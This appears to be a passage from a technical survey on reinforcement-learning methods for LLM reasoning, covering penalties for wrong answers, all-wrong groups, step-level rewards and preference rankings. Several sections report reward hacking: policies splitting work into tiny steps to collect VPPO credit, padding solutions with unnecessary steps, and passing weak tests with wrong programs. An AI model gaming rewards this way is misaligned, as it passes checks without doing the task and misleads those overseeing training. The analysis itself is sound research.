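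Penalising a wrong token can even make the right one less likely. Suppose that the wrong tokens A and B have probabilities of 30% and 69.9%, and the right token, C, again has 0.1%. Penalising A raises B's logit much more than C's, so B rises to 77.9% while C falls to 0.09%. The more common mistake gains all the probability that the less common one loses, plus some of the right answer's.

Averaged over all samples, the penalties still make C more likely, because reducing the total probability of errors raises the probability of the right answer. But in the first case, a single update changes A's logit 400 times as much as C's. The large changes to A and B cancel only over many updates, and can do serious damage before then. The average effect in favour of the correct solution is even weaker when that solution needs several such unlikely tokens.

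This analysis treats one position in the text by itself. In a real model, the same weights produce every token, so a penalty on one problem can improve or worsen the answers to others. Penalizing a failed rollout also lowers the probability of its correct steps, unless the trainer can penalize steps individually. Despite these limits, the calculation explains why a policy can keep replacing one mistake with another. Negative examples work best when the right continuation is already among the likely alternatives, and a group of all-wrong rollouts gives no evidence that it is.

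### Experiments that separate out the all-wrong groups

Two 2025 experiments varied the treatment of all-wrong groups (those in which every response to a problem is wrong) separately from other groups, and their results support different conclusions. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested the parts of GRPO one at a time. They concluded that its main advantage over simpler methods comes from discarding all-wrong groups, and that normalising the rewards matters less. They also found that training only on correct responses was competitive with GRPO. Their method, Reinforce-Rej, discards both all-wrong and all-right groups.

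Nan and colleagues report that performance dropped severely when Xiong and colleagues kept the all-wrong groups and did not normalise the advantages. Either filtering out these groups or normalising the advantages brought the simpler algorithm close to GRPO's performance. Nan and colleagues take this to mean that learning from all-wrong groups requires normalisation. But if normalisation was within each group, as in GRPO, it set every advantage in an all-wrong group to zero, so both remedies worked by preventing these groups from having any effect.

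The second experiment comes from Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*. Their method, LENS, gives a larger penalty to wrong answers in which the policy was more confident. They derive it by treating the policy as a judge of its own answers and fitting it to the verifier's decisions. If π is the probability of a wrong answer, the answer gets the reward

−π / (D − π)

where D is 1 divided by the number of possible correct answers. If there is only one correct answer, D is 1, so a wrong answer with probability 0.5 gets −1 and one with probability 0.1 gets about −0.11.

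A solution several hundred tokens long has a probability of almost zero, which would make its penalty almost zero too. Feng and colleagues therefore replace π with the geometric mean of the solution's token probabilities. In an all-wrong group, they set D to twice the largest of these means. Suppose a group has two wrong solutions, with means of 0.9 and 0.8. D is then 1.8, and the rewards before scaling are −1 and −0.8. Subtracting their average gives advantages of −0.1 and +0.1.

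So LENS penalises the more confident mistake and makes the less confident one more likely, although both are wrong. *CoRPO* (2025) argues, in a discussion of partial rewards, that a failed rollout should never receive a positive advantage, because the policy then learns to repeat failures that were merely less bad than the rest. With LENS, a positive advantage shows only that the failure's wording was less probable, not that the failure was less bad. Feng and colleagues favour less probable failures to encourage exploration, which could move the policy towards either a rare correct approach or rare errors.

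The signal from all-wrong groups is deliberately small. With groups of 16, the formula divides the penalties by 16, and the trainer then multiplies these groups' contribution by 0.25, so no advantage can exceed 1/64 (about 0.016) in magnitude. For comparison, a failed rollout in a GRPO group with one success in 16 gets an advantage of −0.26.

To find out where the improvement came from, Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the new rewards in only some of the groups. The scores are percentages on the MATH test set.

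| New rewards applied to | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| No groups (GRPO) | 56.88 | 82.80 |
| Mixed groups only | 57.42 | 83.20 |
| All-wrong groups only | 58.14 | 83.40 |
| Both | 58.64 | 83.40 |

Changing only the all-wrong groups improved pass@1 by 1.26 points, more than twice the gain from changing only the mixed groups. This is the most direct evidence that all-wrong groups can help training. But each setting had only one training run on this dataset, so chance may explain part of the difference. In separate experiments with two runs each, the full method improved pass@1 by 2.5 points on Llama and 1.5 on Qwen-2.5-3B, but those experiments don't separate the effects of the two kinds of group.

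The scores also don't show whether problems whose sampled answers were all wrong at the start became solvable. Even under ordinary GRPO, the share of all-wrong groups in Feng and colleagues' training fell from about 45% to 35%. Those groups produced no updates, so training on other problems must have carried over.

The two experiments are compatible because they used all-wrong groups differently. A uniform penalty pushes the policy away from everything it has just written. LENS applies small adjustments that cancel within each group, so it changes which mistakes the policy is more likely to make without pushing it away from its own text overall.

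A third method, NGRPO, by Nan and colleagues, calculates advantages as if each group contained one additional rollout with the maximum reward. In an all-wrong group of eight, the mean reward becomes 1/9, and each failure gets an advantage of about −0.35. The added rollout also changes the advantages in mixed groups. With one success in eight, the success's advantage falls from 2.47 to 1.76, and each failure's goes from −0.35 to −0.50. To keep training stable, NGRPO limits changes from penalties more tightly than changes from rewards.

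NGRPO scored 10.9% on the 2025 AIME with one attempt per problem and 60.0% with 256, compared with 10.0% and 53.3% for GRPO. The gap at 256 attempts is two problems. NGRPO also changes the training signal from every group of sampled answers that contains a wrong one, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from groups where every answer was wrong.

### Choosing which mistakes to penalise

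The methods so far penalise whatever mistakes the policy makes. Di, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* that models learn more from mistakes that look convincing. A coherent solution with one false step is close to a correct one, so the model learns more from it than from a garbled answer or a missing answer box.

A separate model, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained to produce plausible wrong solutions. It earned its highest reward when the answer was wrong but the format was right and the reasoning looked good. One automatic judge checked that the output contained real mathematical work, and another scored the reasoning on relevance, consistency, instruction-following and fluency. A reward model trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions added a further score. In one example, this reward model gave +3.34 to a plausible wrong solution, +3.21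 to a correct one, and −3.13 to an ordinary wrong one.

Di and colleagues then trained the target models on preference pairs, each with a correct solution by the target model and a plausible wrong one by the generator. Three models that had already gone through reinforcement learning all improved. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained an average of 2.03% over seven benchmarks. They report that no other kind of negative example they tried beat reinforcement learning alone on all three models.

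Part of this gain may come from differences in style. The target model wrote the correct solutions and the generator wrote the wrong ones, so a model could learn to tell them apart partly by how they are written. The method also requires a correct solution for every pair, so it can't use problems the target model never solves, however many convincing mistakes the generator produces.

*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) compares ways of making negative examples for groups in which every answer is right. Replacing only the final answer of a correct solution restores a difference in rewards, but the penalty also falls on sound reasoning. A second method has the model continue a partial solution towards a chosen wrong answer. Asking the current policy to write an incorrect solution from scratch gave the best average over eight benchmarks. The experiment concerns problems the model has mastered,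 but any penalty on a whole rollout with mostly correct steps has the same problem as replacing the final answer.

### Checkers that can only reject

Sometimes a trainer has little choice but to use negative examples, because the verifier can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. A program that crashes on a public test is wrong, but one that passes may still fail on untested cases. Xu and colleagues call this *one-sided verifiability*. On CodeContests, the training verifier had an average of 1.9 tests per problem, compared with 12 in the full evaluation. About 21% of the Qwen3-4B programs that passed this verifier were wrong. On TACO, another programming benchmark, 64.5% were wrong.

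GRPO rewards every accepted program, including the wrong ones, so it trains the policy to pass the public tests whether or not its programs are correct. On CodeContests, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose after GRPO training but fell to 16.6% after NOPO training.

NOPO limits its penalties in two ways. First, it sets the strength of the penalty for each rollout separately. The penalty has full strength while the rollout is as likely as it was under the base model, and it weakens as the rollout becomes less likely. With the setting Xu and colleagues used, the strength drops to about half when the rollout is some 20,000 times less likely than under the base model. A modest drop in the probability of each of several hundred tokens is enough to produce that change.

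The second limit scales every penalty in a group by the share of the group's rollouts that the checker accepted. If the checker accepts four of 16 programs, the penalties for the other twelve have a quarter of their full strength. If it rejects all 16, the weight is zero and the group has no effect, even though the method is designed to learn only from failures. Xu and colleagues' reason is that a group with no accepted rollouts gives no indication of where the probability should go.

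The researchers compared NOPO with a version without the group weight. On Qwen3-8B, the weighted version solved more problems within 16 attempts on all five benchmarks, averaging 52.1% against 49.4%. This fits the finding of Xiong and colleagues, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of all-failed groups, because the weight also reduces the penalties in mixed groups with few accepted answers. A version that dropped only the all-failed groups would have isolated it. All the methods that relied mainly on penalties could become unstable in long runs, so the researchers stopped at the last model saved before the entropy got out of control.

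For olympiad mathematics, Xu and colleagues had no tests to run, so they had the model check its own solutions. They instructed it to reject a solution only if it could name a specific mistake that changed the answer. Qwen3-4B identified just 12.5% of its wrong solutions, and Qwen3-8B identified 8.8%. With so few negative examples, NOPO beat GRPO by only 0.9 points on the smaller model and did slightly worse on the larger one.

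### Correct answers marked wrong

Negative-only training depends on rejections being right. Rejections by the public tests always are, because a correct program must pass them. The model that checked olympiad solutions was right in 95.8% of its rejections for Qwen3-4B and 97.4% for Qwen3-8B. Combined with Xu and colleagues' other figures, these rates imply that it rejected only about 0.5% and 0.2% of correct solutions, respectively. It rejected so few because it accepted doubtful solutions, which is also why it missed so many errors.

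Checkers that compare final answers as text can reject far more correct answers. Suppose such a checker rejects a third of all correct answers because of their notation, and the model solves a problem in 1% of its rollouts. The share of groups of eight that contain a recognised success then falls from 7.7% to 5.2%. In the other groups, every rollout is marked wrong, so under GRPO any correct solutions in them are lost. Under negative-only training without a group weight, the policy also learns to avoid these solutions.

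The checker rejects one in three correct solutions, but an audit could still report that 99.7% of its rejections are accurate, because nearly everything the model writes on this problem is wrong. If the checker rejects correct solutions at random, training still favours them on average, but a third more slowly.

If a checker always rejects the same notation, the penalties push the model towards other ways of writing the answer. This does no harm if the model can produce one that the checker accepts. If it can't, the checker marks every answer in every group for that problem wrong, however often the model solves it. Rewards alone then cannot distinguish the problem from one the model cannot solve.

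## Giving credit for the correct part of a failed solution

Penalising a failed rollout also lowers the probability of the correct steps before the mistake. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked to find the limit of (eˣ − cos x − x)/x² as x approaches 0. One rollout differentiates the top and bottom of the fraction twice and gets the right answer, 1. Another writes out the power series for eˣ and cos x correctly, but makes a mistake when collecting the x² terms and answers 3/2. The series method would have worked, but an outcome reward penalises the correct expansion along with the mistake.

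Failed solutions often begin with correct steps. Liu and colleagues used a second model to find the first error in each of 3,000 failed solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model. In 88% of them, at least one correct step came before the first error, and the correct opening made up 34% of the steps on average.

They also tested whether the openings are useful. On eight of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, all 32 of the model's attempts failed, but it found the right answer at least once when continuing from the correct openings of those attempts. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they sampled 32 continuations from every opening, which allows up to 1,024 further attempts per problem. Even if the openings don't help, a model with a pass rate of 0.3% fails 32 times in a row 91% of the time and succeeds at least once in 1,024 attempts 95% of the time.

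### From judging answers to judging steps

In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision on grade-school problems. Both led to similar error rates in the final answers, but the researchers needed feedback on the steps, or a reward model that imitated such feedback, to get sound reasoning. Their best system reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0% in earlier work to 3.4%.

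Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual solution steps for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They used these to train a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution, and then used the model to pick the best of many finished solutions to MATH problems. It picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers. The experiment showed that a model can learn to judge steps, but did not use those judgements to train the model that wrote the solutions.

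Human labels are expensive, so in *Math-Shepherd* (2024) Wang, Li and colleagues labelled each step by the share of sampled continuations that reached the right answer. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it both to choose between solutions and for reinforcement learning. Like VinePPO, this method can't distinguish correct steps from wrong ones if no continuation succeeds.

*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning by Eight-Fold* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) used sampled continuations to find the harmful steps in wrong answers. The method starts from a model fine-tuned on correct solutions to machine-written problems. Suppose continuations of a wrong solution succeed 50% of the time after its first step, 50% after its second and 5% after its third. Training then teaches the model to avoid the third step by contrasting it with a better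 continuation from the same point, without penalizing the first two steps.

The "eight-fold" in the title refers to the amount of synthetic data. Training with these step-level negative examples worked about as well as training on eight times as much data made up only of correct solutions. The figure excludes the computation spent on continuations, and it doesn't mean that the model solved eight times as many problems.

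Setlur and different colleagues followed this with the progress rewards that later failed on the hard star graphs. In their own experiments, reinforcement learning with these rewards needed five to six times fewer samples than with outcome rewards. A judge that reads a step and decides whether it is correct is more promising for problems the policy never solves, because it doesn't need any continuation from that step to succeed.

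### Rewarding the steps before the first error

*Save the Good Prefix* presents Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO). Liu and colleagues instruct the policy to number its steps. When a rollout ends in a wrong answer, an existing process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scores each step, and the first step that scores below 0.8 counts as the first error.

They use the scores for nothing else. It is hard to say what a score of 0.6 for a step should mean, but people can check which step contains the first mistake. ProcessBench, a benchmark of solutions in which people have marked that step, can measure how well a judge finds it. On 1,700 solutions with wrong answers, the judge picked the marked step 63.2% of the time, an earlier step 25.0% and a later one 7.3%. In the other 4.5% it found no error. During training, a rollout in which the judge finds no error gets no partial credit.

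Every token of a correct rollout starts with a value of 1. In a failed rollout, the tokens in the rewarded part of the correct opening start with α, which is 0.5 in the main experiments, and the rest start with 0. The trainer averages these values within each rollout, averages the results over the group, and subtracts that group average from every token's value. It does not divide the result by σ.

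Suppose the rewarded part covers 30% of each failed rollout in a group of eight. The advantages are then:

| Correct rollouts | Tokens of a correct rollout | Rewarded opening of a failed one | Rest of a failed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | none | +0.35 | −0.15 |
| 1 of 8 | +0.74 | +0.24 | −0.26 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.21 | −0.29 | −0.79 |

An all-wrong group therefore produces an update that favours the correct openings. On easier problems, where the group average exceeds 0.5, even a correct opening gets a negative advantage, though a smaller one than the error that follows. Liu and colleagues set these negative values to zero when training an instruction-tuned model, but got better results on base models by leaving them unchanged.

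VPPO also changes the training signal when a correct and an incorrect rollout begin the same way. In another example, a quadratic p has p(1) = 1, p(2) = 3 and p(3) = 2, and the task is to find the only non-integer solution of p(p(x)) = x. Two rollouts find the formula for p by the same derivation. One then solves p(x) = x and correctly finds 8/3, while the other gives 5/3 without a calculation. If these two make up the group, GRPO gives every token an advantage of +1 in the correct rollout and −1 in the failed one, so the advantages cancel on the shared derivation. With VPPO, if the rewarded opening fills 60% of the failed rollout, the shared steps get +0.35 from the correct rollout and −0.15 from the failed one, and the wrong ending gets −0.65.

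The cancellation that Liu and colleagues describe as a conflict is partly reasonable. When all rollouts begin the same way, the opening can't explain why some succeeded. When they begin differently, GRPO's updates favour, on balance, the opening that succeeded more often. But GRPO cannot learn from eight rollouts that an opening was sound if every continuation failed, as with the power series.

### Gains and a way to inflate them

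Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen models on MATH problems, with eight rollouts per problem. The table shows the average percent accuracy across eight mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B, non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 16.8 | 37.1 |
| GRPO | 33.7 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| GRPO without division by σ | 34.0 | 37.0 | 43.3 |
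| Outcome reward mixed with average step score | 31.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| VPPO | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

VPPO gains 1.0 to 1.5 points over the version of GRPO that also leaves out the division, which is the fairest comparison. For the 8-billion-parameter model, about three quarters of the gain comes from one competition, the February 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament, where the score rose from 6.7% to 12.9%. The judge made each training step take about 10% longer.

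With 128 attempts per problem on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the gains over standard GRPO were larger, at 3.5, 6.6 and 2.5 points for the three models. All three also solved more problems than their base models did with the same number of attempts, so the training did not narrow the range of problems they could solve. The experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from groups in which every solution was wrong, because VPPO changes the reward in every group that contains a failure.

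Liu and colleagues initially rewarded every step before the first error, and the policy began to split its work into ever smaller steps. A long step that contains an error earns no credit, but if the same work is split into ten short steps and the error is in the eighth, the first seven earn credit. On one exercise about inverse functions, the resulting model used 26 numbered steps, while a model trained with the final version of the reward used four.

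The final version gives no reward for the last part of the opening, a stretch as long as the problem statement, so small steps just before the error usually earn nothing. This kept the number of steps down and raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average from 34.4% to 35.4%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge having no principled reason for this length. Values of α, which sets the size of the partial credit, gave almost identical averages from 0.3 to 0.7, but 0.9 reduced the average to 33.0%, below GRPO's.

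### A tree with one correct path

Liu and colleagues prove that crediting correct openings can save an exponential number of samples. They model a problem as a tree in which the policy chooses between two options at each of H steps, and only one of the 2^H complete paths ends in the right answer. The policy starts by choosing at random and updates after each rollout. They assume a perfect judge that credits exactly the part of the rollout that follows the correct path.

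The theorem concerns the expected number of rollouts before the policy succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε. Up to constant factors, this number is

- at least 2^H / (ηH) with outcome rewards
- at most (H / (ηα)) · log(H/ε) with credit for the correct opening

where η is the learning rate.

For a tree with 20 steps, a random policy succeeds about once in a million rollouts, and it learns nothing from outcome rewards until its first success. If correct openings get credit, half of the initial rollouts are rewarded for the first step. If η is 1 and α is 0.5, ten credited rollouts raise the probability of choosing that step from 50% to 99%. Nearly all rollouts then reach the second step on the correct path, half of them take the correct second step, and the process repeats. The policy learns all 20 steps in fewer than 500 rollouts on average.

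The proof does not cover a judge that makes mistakes. The tree suggests that stopping too early does damage, although Liu and colleagues argue that only stopping too late does, because after an early stop the policy still gets credit only for correct steps. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects each correct step with probability 5%. Credit then reaches the twentieth step in 36% of the rollouts that deserve it, which is tolerable. At 30%, it does so in fewer than one in a thousand, so the number of rollouts needed again grows exponentially with depth. In an all-wrong group, VPPO also gives a negative advantage to the correct steps after an early stop, whereas GRPO would give them zero advantage.

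If the judge credits a wrong step only occasionally, the correct option still gains more on average, and learning just takes longer. It is more serious if the judge credits a wrong option every time. The reward then doesn't favor either option, and the policy may settle on the wrong one because it happened to sample it more often. If five of the 20 steps are like this, a policy that guesses at them gets all five right in one rollout out of 32. If all 20 are, the odds are back to one in a million.

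In the theorem's tree, the judge counts any departure from the correct path as an error. The process reward model in the experiments detects false statements, so in mathematics it is likely to miss steps that leave every path to the answer without stating anything false. A real problem also has many correct paths, which makes it easier than the tree. The theorem explains why credit for correct openings could matter most on the hardest problems, but it can't predict the size of the gain.

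### Scoring a failure by its correct share

An earlier method, SGPO, gives each failed rollout a single score. *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2025) uses a language model to find the first error, then divides the number of steps before it by the total. A five-step solution with its first error at step three scores 2/5. An S-shaped function then turns this share into a reward between 0 and 1. With a midpoint of 0.5 and a steepness of 10, the most natural reading of the published constants, 2/5 becomes 0.27 and 4/5 becomes 0.95.

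In online training, Chen and colleagues apply these rewards only to all-wrong groups, and only in the first three of 12 passes through the data. GRPO then treats them like any other rewards. If a group has two failures that score 2/5 and 4/5, every token of the better one gets +1 and every token of the other gets −1. The policy therefore learns to repeat the better failure's mistake along with its four correct steps, and to avoid the other's two correct steps. VPPO would favour the correct opening steps of both and discourage both errors. If all the failures in a group get the same score, SGPO produces no update, though Chen and colleagues say they rarely saw this.

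The judge also receives a reference solution, so it can compare steps instead of solving the problem. This makes its task easier but gives up one of the main advantages of outcome rewards, which is that they need only a final answer.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, averaged 63.7% over nine benchmarks when trained with GRPO and 64.9% to 66.2% with SGPO, depending on the judge. Four other models gained 0.7 to 1.0 points with SGPO. On the 209 problems in five of the benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each, the SGPO model solved ten that the GRPO model missed, and the GRPO model solved one that the SGPO model missed.

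The averages combine very different results. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 35.7% to 39.7% on a Chinese graduate entrance exam but fell from 28.3% to 24.6% on the 2025 AIME. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of failures a model produces. If a solution goes wrong almost immediately, or is short and confused, the position of its first error provides little information and the judge's own mistakes add noise. The position is more informative in a long solution with one slip near the end.

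Many of the informative failures were solutions cut off at the training limit of 8,192 tokens. The stronger models wrote about 6,000 tokens per rollout on average, compared with about 1,000 for the weaker ones. A truncated solution with no errors deserves credit, but the policy may already have been able to solve that problem with more tokens. Some of SGPO's gain may therefore come from problems whose solutions didn't fit within the limit, rather than from problems the policy couldn't solve.

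A separate experiment trained models offline only on groups of six solutions that were all wrong. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct improved from 64.2% to 69.5% on the 2023 AMC, an American school competition, and beat a version trained only on correct solutions. But on the collection that supplied the training problems, it rose only from 34.6% to 36.5%, and the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 31.7% to 30.1%. The models clearly learned something about mathematics in general from the failures, but this training did much less to help them solve the training problems.

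When Liu and colleagues compared SGPO with GRPO, SGPO did worse on both base models and slightly better on the instruction-tuned one. Their test may understate how well SGPO can work, because the constants they used, which SGPO's developers had emailed them, give a solution that is 2/5 correct a reward of about 0.0000001. Dividing by σ can enlarge such tiny differences when every solution in the group is wrong, but they are negligible when the group also contains correct solutions.

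### DeepSeek-AI's objections

DeepSeek-AI also tried process reward models, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for abandoning them. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, checking whether a step is correct is hard, since automatic labels may be unreliable and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, the policy comes to exploit a learned reward model, and retraining that model takes more computation and complicates the system. The paper acknowledges that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers.

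Later work avoids the problem of defining steps but doesn't solve it. A program can easily separate numbered steps, but the policy decides where each one ends, which allowed it to write 26 of them. SGPO's share has a similar weakness, because 2/5 becomes 2/3 if the policy writes its last three steps as one. Neither method gives credit for anything after the first error, even if the policy notices the mistake and recovers, as it may in a long chain of thought. This suits short, orderly solutions better, and Liu and colleagues limited theirs to 4,096 tokens.

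Later results on judging steps are more encouraging. A fixed 7-billion-parameter judge improved training even though it finds the exact step where a solution goes wrong less than two thirds of the time. However, the judge specialised in mathematics and was larger than two of the three policies it judged. There may be no comparable judge for problems at the limit of what the best models can do, unless someone supplies a reference solution, as Chen and colleagues did.

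The best-supported objection is that policies can exploit step rewards. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), Gao, Xu and colleagues found that policies could collect reward by repeating correct but unnecessary steps. Adding up step scores encourages this. If each sound step scores 0.9, five steps that solve the problem total 4.5, while thirty trivial ones total 27. In *Stop Summation* (2025), Cheng, Xiong and colleagues proposed valuing a solution by its worst remaining step, so that extra steps don't increase its value.

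Averaging the step scores removes the reward for length but leaves an incentive to write safe, easy steps. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, a reward with 80% of its weight on the average step score did worse than GRPO on all three models. VPPO gives the policy less to exploit, because it uses the judge only on wrong answers and always rewards a failure less than a success. It also didn't require retraining the judge. The policy still exploited the loophole in the numbering, so designers have to watch for exploitation even when the judge's scores are not the reward.

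### Exact checks on single tactics

A proof in Lean is a sequence of steps called tactics, and Lean checks whether each one is valid. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, use these checks to score every tactic in a failed proof, without a learned judge or human labels. Valid tactics before the first error get −0.05. The first invalid tactic gets −0.1, and so does every tactic after it, because the later tactics start from a broken proof. In a successful proof, every tactic gets 1.

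The trainer subtracts the group's success rate from these values and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic. That token usually names the tactic and so commits the prover to a course of action. In an all-wrong group, the ordinary advantage and the success rate are both zero, so valid tactics receive −0.05 and the rest receive −0.1. The prover is therefore still penalized for a correct opening, but less than for an invalid tactic.

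Kim and Yun trained two 7-billion-parameter provers, with four attempts at each of 10,000 statements. One of them, STP-Lean, solved 56.7% of the miniF2F test with 64 attempts per problem before this training, 57.9% after GRPO and 59.2% after GRPO with tactic rewards. The tactic rewards therefore added about three solved problems. On ProofNet, a set of university-level statements, all three versions solved about 19%. For the other prover, adding tactic rewards to GRPO raised the score by 0.4 percentage points on miniF2F and 0.9 on ProofNet.

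The exact check may not be responsible for all of this. When Kim and Yun gave valid and invalid tactics in failed proofs the same penalty of −0.1, STP-Lean did slightly better on miniF2F with 32 attempts (57.7% instead of 57.1%) and slightly worse with 64 (58.7% instead of 59.2%). Treating the two kinds of tactic differently helped with both 32 and 64 attempts only on ProofNet, by about one percentage point.

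An attempt at a 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad problem shows what the check misses. The task is to find every function f from integers to integers for which f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b. The usual solution sets a to 0 and then to 1, keeps b general, and deduces that f changes by the same amount from each integer to the next. The trained prover instead substituted nine specific pairs of numbers, such as a = 1 and b = 2, and simplified the results. It then called a tactic for linear arithmetic, which can't reason about an unknown function, and Lean reported the first error.

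All nine substitutions are valid, but arithmetic on them could not have finished the proof. The arithmetic tactic got a larger penalty than the substitutions, which got −0.05 each, the same as the opening steps of a proof that failed only on its last line.

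## Training on orderings of solutions

Comparing whole attempts requires less detailed feedback than judging individual steps. Knowing which of two failed attempts came closer is enough to produce a training update, even when every attempt in the group is wrong.

Wrong solutions to programming problems are easy to compare, because a wrong program often passes some of its tests. Suppose a problem has four tests and the model writes four programs. Program A passes tests 1, 2 and 3, B passes 1 and 2, C passes only 3, and D passes none. An all-or-nothing reward gives all four programs 0.

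One program is clearly better than another if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. By this rule, A is better than B, C and D, and both B and C are better than D. This ranks every pair except B and C, each of which passes a test the other fails. A ranking that can leave pairs uncompared is a *partial order*. A *total order* ranks every pair, and two total orders agree with the five comparisons above: A, B, C, D and A, C, B, D.

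The table shows how strongly three methods push each program's probability up or down at the first update. Each method has its own scale, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Program | Tests passed | Five pairs | Full ranking A, B, C, D | GRPO with the share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | +1.50 | +0.75 | +1.34 |
| B | 1, 2 | 0 | +0.42 | +0.45 |
| C | 3 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.45 |
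| D | none | −1.50 | −1.08 | −1.34 |

### Learning from pairs

The five-pair column uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a score s and assumes that item i beats item j with probability

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

Training minimises −log P for each observed comparison. When all scores are equal, each comparison has probability 0.5 and pushes the winner's score up by 0.5 and the loser's down by 0.5. A wins three comparisons, so its total push is +1.5. B and C each lose to A and beat D, so their pushes cancel. As A pulls ahead and D falls behind, B and C stay level, as they should, because the comparisons give no reason to rank one above the other.

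Scores like these can train a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues in 2023, applies the same loss directly to the policy. The score of a solution y to problem x is

s(y) = β · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where π is the policy, π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, and β is a constant, often 0.1. If training has made A ten times as likely as before and D a tenth as likely, their scores are +0.23 and −0.23, and the implied probability that A beats D is 61%.

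In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) applied DPO to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They sampled up to five solutions to each of 2,000 problems to obtain both a correct and a wrong one, then trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer the correct one. Accuracy on 350 test problems rose from 83.1% to 86.6%, a gain of about twelve problems, part of which may be chance. Their pairs always contain a correct solution, but the loss does not require one and applies equally to A and B.

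The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two programs' scores, so it can fall even when both become less likely, for example if the better program becomes half as likely and the worse one a hundredth as likely. Training on pairs of wrong programs therefore doesn't necessarily make the better one more common. As with penalties for wrong answers, the lost probability has to go to other programs, and the comparison doesn't determine which ones.

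### Full rankings and graphs

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to whole lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. The probability of the ranking A, B, C, D is

e^s_A / (e^s_A + e^s_B + e^s_C + e^s_D) × e^s_B / (e^s_B + e^s_C + e^s_D) × e^s_C / (e^s_C + e^s_D)

With equal scores this is 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/24. The model requires a full ranking, so the trainer has to put either B or C ahead of the other. Putting B ahead pushes B up by 0.42 and C down by 0.08, although the tests don't show that B is better. Putting C ahead swaps the two numbers, and training equally on both rankings pushes B and C up by 0.17 each.

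*Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that doesn't need the missing comparison. GraphDPO draws an arrow from each solution to every solution it beats, and compares each solution only with those below it. Training favors A over B, C and D, and favors B and C only over D. B and C are never compared with each other, so training doesn't favor either over the other.

The researchers at Amazon report that GraphDPO beat pairwise and listwise methods on GSM8K, MATH and the programming benchmark APPS. But in all their experiments they sorted the solutions into ranked layers, with tied or uncompared solutions sharing a layer. The four programs fit this scheme only if the layers follow the comparisons, with A on top, B and C in the middle, and D at the bottom. Liu and colleagues describe programs that pass different tests at the same pass rate as sharing a layer. B and C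 have different pass rates, so layers based on pass rates would put B above C.

Many partial orders don't fit into layers. For example, if a program E passes only test 1, then B is better than E, but C can't be compared with either, so C would have to share a layer with both. GraphDPO's loss can handle this case, but Liu and colleagues did not test it. Their results support grouping tied solutions but are weak evidence about partial orders in general.

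GraphDPO also gets no training signal from an all-wrong group if the only information is whether each answer is right, because all the solutions then share one layer and no arrows remain. The method can add a verified solution above everything the policy wrote, with extra weight early in training when few rollouts are correct. This produces an update, but most of the new information comes from the verified solution.

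### Rewarding the share of tests passed

A simpler approach keeps GRPO and replaces the all-or-nothing reward with the share of tests passed. The four programs get rewards of 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.28, so their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

Ranking solutions by how many tests they pass compares every pair, including B and C, but it assumes that all tests matter equally. Suppose C uses the right algorithm but mishandles some simple inputs, while A and B try every possibility and will always be too slow for test 4. The update then makes the slow method more common and the right algorithm rarer.

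The size of A's advantage is also a danger. With all-or-nothing rewards, a lone correct program in a group of four gets an advantage of +1.73. A gets more than three quarters of that for a wrong program. Dividing by the standard deviation also hides how bad the whole group is. If the problem had 100 tests and the programs passed three, two, one and none of them, the advantages would be the same. *CoRPO* warned about this situation, in which the policy learns to repeat a failure because the other failures were worse. Some tests also reward programs that don't try to solve the problem. On a yes-or-no problem, a program that always prints "yes" passes every test whose answer is yes.

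Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found a case where partial credit failed on its own but helped as a first stage. They built DELTA, a collection of synthetic programming problems. Some are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They invented a text syntax for these factories and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have seen the solutions. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept tapes that contain a given sequence of colours.

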